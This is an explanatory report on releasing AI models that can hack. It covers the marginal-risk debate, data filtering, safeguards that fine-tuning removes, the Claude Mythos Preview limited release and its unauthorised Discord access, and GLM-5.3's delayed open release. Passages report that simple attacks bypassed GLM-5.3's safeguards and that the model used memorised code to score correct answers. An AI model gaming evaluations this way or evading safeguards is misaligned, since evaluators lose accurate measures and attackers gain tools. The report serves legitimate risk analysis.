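*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen company safety policies published by October 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, refer explicitly or implicitly to comparisons with competitors. Some of these policies allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aircraft manufacturer could get a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

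They also explain why the total risk could rise even if the new model is no more capable than its rivals. A company may overestimate a rival's model or overlook some of its safeguards. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users. Two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than alone. Developers can also use open-weight models to help build newer models. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training.

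There is also a moral objection. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally supports using marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but warns that each company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

### Fixed limits

Defenders of the marginal risk standard can reply that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one, and that it would deprive researchers and small companies of the model's benefits. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when evidence makes them confident of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

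This is a good argument for the fifth release in the example, once the other four are public, but it is less persuasive as a rule for all five. Each developer can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, even though the developers could have prevented most of the increase by agreeing to stop earlier.

One remedy is to keep using marginal risk but measure it from a fixed starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline of technology from about 2023 from one that includes the most dangerous AI models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state their choice and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

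Developers can also limit a model's capabilities regardless of what competitors have released, and OpenAI's High threshold works roughly this way. But Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy lets it adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High model without comparable protection. The company says it would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but a competitor's release can still influence which safeguards OpenAI requires.

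Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model. They divide models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. It should restrict or stage access if the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, and suspend the release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of biological or cyber danger. They also advise developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases has changed what they should release.

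The limits can still change under this approach, because they depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack. That seems reasonable, since the same model can do less harm if laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA and software companies fix vulnerabilities faster. Raising a limit for this reason is different from raising it because a competitor ignored it.

A fixed limit is harder to apply than a comparison because developers cannot measure a model's total risk in points and have to infer it from tests like those in the gpt-oss study. A voluntary limit also restrains only the developers that adopt it. Transformer reports that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open-weight models without presenting comparable evaluations. Z.AI, which helped write the three-zone framework, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 after only a short delay.

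### Filtering the training data

Worst-case tests would matter less if developers could publish models that had never learned anything especially dangerous. OpenAI tried to get closer to this with gpt-oss by filtering some hazardous material from its training data, particularly material about biological weapons, and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets.

To see whether the filtering had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the filtering had no clear effect. They saw a possible benefit in this result, since an attacker might not gain much by training the model on the missing biology texts.

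Other researchers had more success with filtering in 2025, producing the models whose missing knowledge of biological weapons was hard to restore. Casper and colleagues describe one experiment in which filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. According to Tse and colleagues, filtered models do no worse on unrelated tasks.

The difference may come from how thoroughly each developer filtered its training data. A model trained on half of the biology texts may learn nearly as much as one trained on all of them. Casper and colleagues suspect that such details matter, but say it's hard to compare results because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. The gpt-oss result also only compares two models that may have differed in other ways. A better test would be to train the same model twice, with and without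 the filter.

Even careful filtering works only for some dangers. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing data about a whole scientific field can be effective, but removing data about narrower scientific topics has worked less well. Filtering is especially difficult in cybersecurity, because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has learned much of what an attacker needs. Filtering out this knowledge would also make a model less useful to programmers and defenders.

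Better reasoning could weaken filtering too. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model might work out for itself what the developer removed.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training instead leaves dangerous knowledge in the training data, then tries to build refusals or "unlearning" so deeply into the finished model that removing them would take nearly as much effort as training it again.

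So far nobody has come close to this. Tse and colleagues cite attacks that defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, which suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. Casper says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current defences fail after dozens of steps of malicious fine-tuning, though the best have lasted for several hundred.

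Developers can also overestimate their own defences. A safeguard may withstand the attack its designers had in mind but fail when someone edits the weights directly, compresses the model or merges it with another. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the full range of changes users could make. In November 2026 they still listed durable safeguards and reliable ways to test them among the field's unsolved problems.

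Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so researchers can only hope to make this more expensive. If better methods raised the cost from $50 to $5,000, most people who wanted an uncensored model would no longer make their own. But one person willing to pay could publish the result for everyone else, as people already do with altered models. To keep uncensored copies out of circulation, the cost would have to deter even the most determined person able to make one, and the attacker OpenAI imagined could spend more than a million dollars.

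Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model during training. A developer could then publish the rest of the weights and keep the dangerous parts on its own servers for approved users. If this worked, a biologist could apply to use the full model, and the developer wouldn't have to give everyone else the same abilities. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this method only in small models.

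## Claude Mythos Preview: limited release and the Discord group that got in

Developers who cannot yet separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest can keep the whole model on their own servers and choose who uses it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Members of a private Discord group reportedly started using the model on the day it was announced.

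### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

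One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

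The model could write working attacks as well as find flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for ways to take over computers remotely. They left it running overnight and had a complete attack program by morning.

Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some might release theirs carelessly. It wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix its flaws first. Anthropic said it couldn't offer such models to everyone until it had better safeguards, which it planned to test on a less capable model. Such safeguards are hard to design because a programmer checking their own code and a criminal studying the same code can send identical requests.

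Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model's abilities and risks. It had never before done this for a model it wasn't selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### What the partners received and found

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. The company named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't publish a full list.

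The partners could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and test their defences by simulating attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

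It published its first results on 22 May, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

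Anthropic didn't say in its update how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities the partners had fixed. They probably fixed many, since a company can repair its own code without waiting for anyone else, and the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained more than five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic also didn't say who had rated the flaws' severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and found that 91% were real but only 62% were that severe. If the partners' total relied on the model's ratings, it may be too high.

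### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic has published better figures for its search of open-source software, which covered more than 1,000 projects by May. After a model flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms usually tries to reproduce it and reassesses its severity. Anthropic or the firm then reports it to the software's maintainers, often volunteers, who have to write a patch that users then have to install. Some maintainers prefer to skip the outside review, which gets them the reports sooner but leaves them to weed out the mistakes.

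*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for 22 May, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated. The totals cover flaws of every severity, including some that other Claude models found.

| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
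| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic said in May that most maintainers were still within the 90 days the industry usually allows before a flaw's details become public. It also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

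By November the 90 days had passed for every report made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those early reports, about 60% would still have had no known patch. Some of the unpatched reports may have been false alarms or about flaws too minor to fix. Anthropic also hadn't yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the early discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data", because almost none of the flaws had a patch and Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

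Anthropic has partly answered the objection with a public list of hashes, which are codes computed from the details of each flaw. Once the company publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the company hasn't changed its account since posting it. The list, which had 7,349 entries in November, will eventually let outsiders check many of the open-source findings, but not the flaws that partners found in their own software.

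The slow patching matters because a head start helps defenders only if they finish repairs before it ends. CyberScoop cited a joint report in which three security organisations said they expected that attackers with AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. That August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced an open-weight model with comparable hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

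### The Discord group

On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since launch day. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. Extracts in Slashdot's post of the same title suggest this person was a contractor who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company. The group used the contractor's permissions and outside information about where Anthropic hosts its models to reach Mythos Preview.

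Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The table lists the main statements about the incident, who made each one, and what supports it.

| Statement | Who made it | Public support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's source | The source showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration |
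| They started on 7 April | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| They got in through a contractor | Bloomberg's source | Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor |
| They didn't use it for hacking | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| They could use other unreleased Claude models | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| The access didn't spread beyond the vendor's systems | Anthropic | Anthropic said it had no evidence that it had, while still investigating |

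The source said the group wanted to play with new models rather than cause damage, and had given Mythos Preview tasks such as building simple websites. This is plausible for a group of enthusiasts, and a criminal gang would have had little reason to demonstrate its access to a journalist. But the source had an obvious interest in making the episode sound harmless. The source also said the group chose such tasks partly to avoid detection, so its members knew Anthropic would object. Anthropic could probably confirm or refute the source's account from the model's request logs, but it hasn't published anything from them.

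Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access when the story appeared. Nobody has publicly confirmed when that access ended. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, notes that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it.

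Anthropic has since tightened its rules for customers. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June had to meet security requirements before they got access. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has required customers who want the model for offensive testing to run background checks, use devices their organisation controls and adopt phishing-resistant logins. These rules would make it harder for an employee to let friends in, but Anthropic hasn't linked them to the Discord incident. They also apply to customers, and contractors evaluating models for Anthropic may work under different arrangements.

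### Access without the weights

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that unauthorised access "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the partner organisations could use the model. As with LLaMA, one unreliable person was enough to give outsiders access.

There are no reports that the Discord group copied the weights of Mythos Preview, though, so Anthropic could shut its members out by cancelling the contractor's permissions. Meta could not shut out people who had already downloaded LLaMA's weights.

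Even so, ending the group's access couldn't take back what the model had already produced. If members had spent the two weeks looking for flaws in widely used software, they could have kept the results and used or sold them later. Each attack would have worked until developers wrote a patch and users installed it, which could take months, judging by the open-source figures.

Lindner also concluded that if a "random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this. A foreign intelligence service has more resources than a group of hobbyists, but it wouldn't necessarily have someone with a contractor's permissions.

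### Objections to the limited release

The incident embarrassed Anthropic because it had called the model dangerous and then failed to control who used it. It was also the company's second lapse. Fortune had first learned of the model from details Anthropic left in a publicly accessible database. The Next Web describes the Discord case as a vendor's security failure as much as Anthropic's. That fairly describes how the group got in, but Anthropic chose its vendors and decided what they could access. The Next Web also points out that Anthropic was then suing the US Department of Defense, and that its case rested partly on the claim that it strictly controls its most capable models.

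Other critics objected to a private company deciding who could defend themselves first. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The company had a reasonable principle for choosing partners, and said a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But outsiders couldn't check how it applied the principle without a full list of partners. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. In 2021, a Stanford report had proposed something similar for staged releases.

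Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* cites a report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical systems in the US, had no access on 21 April. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using the model, and the White House was working on a version for other agencies. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before the launch, but it's unclear why CISA, the agency most concerned with civilian defence, wasn't among the early users.

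Governments had wider access by June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had joined. Later that month, a US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026).

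Another objection is commercial. Early access may help large security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks against smaller competitors, and describing a model as too dangerous to release attracts attention. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had restricted a hacking model of its own a week earlier. A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), instead praised Anthropic for a "public-spirited process".

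In independent tests, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks, which suggests that the model's abilities were more than marketing. But researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the security company Aisle claimed that its own system did better on several tasks. If these claims are right, restricting Mythos Preview prevented less harm than Anthropic implied, because attackers had other tools.

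Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools available, so the two companies agree that many more defenders need access but disagree about whether to check them first.

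### OpenAI's scheme for verified defenders

OpenAI chose to vet many people instead of selecting a few organisations. On 14 April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work and that refuses fewer legitimate security requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The company planned to offer it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Applicants must prove their identity, and OpenAI monitors how they use the model.

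OpenAI forbids even approved users to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Everyone else gets a version with stronger safeguards. An OpenAI executive said this arrangement would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI also gave American and British government evaluators access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards.

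OpenAI's approach reaches smaller teams sooner but relies more on identity checks and monitoring to catch dishonest applicants. Anthropic relied more on choosing its partners, though the Discord group gained access without being chosen. In June OpenAI made the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and Axios reported that the model beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests.

### How Anthropic widened access

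Anthropic gradually moved towards a similar system. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with filters that divert risky security requests, but kept Mythos 5 restricted. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would also catch some legitimate work. In August it made Mythos 5's security abilities available through other companies' security products and offered open-source developers $35 million of free use, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

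On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. All three include its Mythos models, but they allow different kinds of work.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
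| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher can now apply for the Defense level with a government ID and a description of their work, whereas six months earlier Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. The higher levels require more evidence, such as professional certifications or a record of finding vulnerabilities. Glasswing's members move to the Specialized level, where Anthropic now reviews new applications with the US government.

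Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse a model or share their login, so Anthropic limits what one careless or dishonest user can do. Customers at the Defense level must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key will soon stop working even if nobody notices the theft. From 15 December, these customers can't use long-lived keys at all. Anthropic also requires most customers to let it retain records of their use, and it can withdraw access if it sees them breaking its rules.

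## GLM-5.3: a two-week delay before open release

Anthropic could widen access to its Mythos models gradually because it kept their weights private. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable hacking skills. The company said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security tests and strengthening the model's safeguards.

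Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks. Concordia AI co-wrote a guide to those risks with Z.ai, so it isn't entirely independent.

### Who had access before the weights came out

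Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, its June model, on longer and more varied tasks. Axios reported that these included finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai expected the model to get better at finding flaws, but not to become more than twice as good at writing exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

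Z.ai first shared the model with selected partners. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities among the testers, along with six Chinese security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and the Linux kernel. It published this total on the day it announced the model, so much of the testing must have happened before the two weeks began. Axios credits Z.ai's GLM models in general with finding the vulnerabilities, so earlier versions may have found some of them.

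Before releasing the weights, Z.ai was already selling access to the hosted model beyond its partners, through an API and subscriptions that started at $18 a month. It planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which it had first offered anonymously on other companies' platforms under the name Ox Alpha.

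Z.ai's two-week target pointed to a release around 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, reports that the main model's weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. The delay therefore lasted between 11 and 14 days. By 2 September, people had downloaded the main model 94,403 times and the smaller Flash model 441,348 times.

Flash has a standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files. Z.ai wrote its own licence for the main model, and noze found that it follows the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition. A company whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any 12 months must pass a security review before selling access to the model, and Z.ai decides the scope of that review. This could let Z.ai influence how the largest cloud companies protect the model. The condition doesn't affect smaller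 hosts or people who run the model privately, and criminals would ignore it.

### What changed during the delay

Z.ai described three kinds of safeguard: screening risky requests, monitoring what the model does, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Any improvements Z.ai made to screening and monitoring during the delay protected only its own service. People who downloaded the weights got just the trained refusals, which they could remove. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication.

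Some users did notice stricter refusals. One complained on Hugging Face, in *More refusals than 5.2*, that GLM-5.3's refusals used the same language and reasoning as Claude's. Another user, GrizzlyBear5678, wrote in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that the model sometimes made it impossible to get anything done. Two complaints are weak evidence, and Z.ai may have added these refusals before it announced the model.

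The hacking scores in the model card are identical to those Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the later safety work didn't affect them or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests. The card includes no results from the partners' safety tests or from a worst-case test of a fine-tuned version, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Z.ai also set the length of the delay at the start. It might have postponed publication again if its partners had found something alarming, but it doesn't seem to have said which findings would have led to another delay.

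### How Z.ai measured the model's hacking skills

Z.ai reported results from three public tests. In CyberGym, a model has to find known flaws in source code and prove they are real by triggering them. ExploitBench starts from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. In ExploitGym, a model tries to write exploits for 869 tasks within a time limit.

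| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

(Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from Moonshot. The model card attributes the Mythos 5 scores to Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of the same model.)

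GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws, but clearly behind them at exploiting flaws. Its largest improvement over GLM-5.2 was in exploitation. ExploitBench also gives models credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash, so a score of 54.4% doesn't mean that the model broke into the browser in 54.4% of cases.

For the ExploitGym time limits, Z.ai didn't use clock time but converted each model's running time using a typical speed for that model, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. If this means that a faster model can write more before its time runs out, GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much text as Kimi K3, and part of its lead comes from speed. noze instead interprets the rule as giving each model the same number of tokens. Z.ai didn't list the Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol results among those it measured itself,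 so other testers may have used different conditions.

Memorisation can also raise a score. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can spot a flaw by noticing what has changed. Z.ai cut off web access and removed the projects' change histories in its CyberGym test, but these steps don't remove what a model learned in training. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation may inflate all the scores in the table.

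### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's researchers quoted this result on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported their own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview.

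*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports as its main result that GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Both models failed most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying in private and needs only one working exploit.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards switched on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

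Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It competes with Z.ai, has accused the company of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and benefits if customers think cheap open-weight models are dangerous. The results also support Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, had a similar interest when he warned in August that models like GLM-5.3 would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

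Other evidence supports much of Anthropic's account, though. In July CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The two testers used different set-ups, but Z.ai had no obvious reason to help Anthropic's argument. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

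Irregular's results support the finding about weak safeguards. It asked the published version of GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents, and the model refused none of them. The model completed three at least once, moving between several machines and repairing its own scripts when they failed, but never completed the other ten. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model.

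GLM-5.2 had shown the same weakness. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. Refusing only when a request states a malicious purpose gives little protection, because attackers can leave the purpose out. So the users who complained about GLM-5.3's refusals and the testers who saw none may both be right.

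A bypass rate matters most for people who use the hosted model or download the official weights and leave them unchanged. By October, others could use uncensored copies of GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, so even a bypass rate of zero wouldn't have kept the model's abilities from them.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anthropic's comparison puts GLM-5.3 less than five months behind Mythos Preview. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar gap for earlier models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and measured how long after the most recent leading closed models with similar results they were released. The gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

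The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

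The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on company networks. AISI described one in detail, a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on separate tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skills or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

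Open-weight models also cost less to use. One full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services, and an attacker might not either.

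AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so they may have been slightly closer to the closed ones than its results suggest. On the other hand, the simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also warned that no one could tell from the gap in July whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month.

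Later estimates differ because they measure different skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that an index by the research organisation Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In Irregular's attack scenarios, closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

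| Who measured it | Skill | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Several hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | Browser exploits | GLM-5.3 | Less than 5 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular | Multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | About 8 months |

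In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind at carrying out long attacks than at short tasks. Defenders worried mainly about new browser exploits therefore have less time than the average lag, while those worried about fully automated break-ins may have more.

### Kimi K3 as evidence against the alarm

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, seemed to show that open-weight models weren't yet very dangerous. The British and American institutes tested it jointly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench but never made the browser run an attacker's code, the most serious result. The best closed models, tested without their outer safeguards, did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

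On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

An attacker who is willing to try many companies doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 52% for 7 attempts and 90% for 22. The true rate may differ from 10%, since one success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate it well. A real company might also notice the first failed attempt and block the rest, but the attacker could still try other companies.

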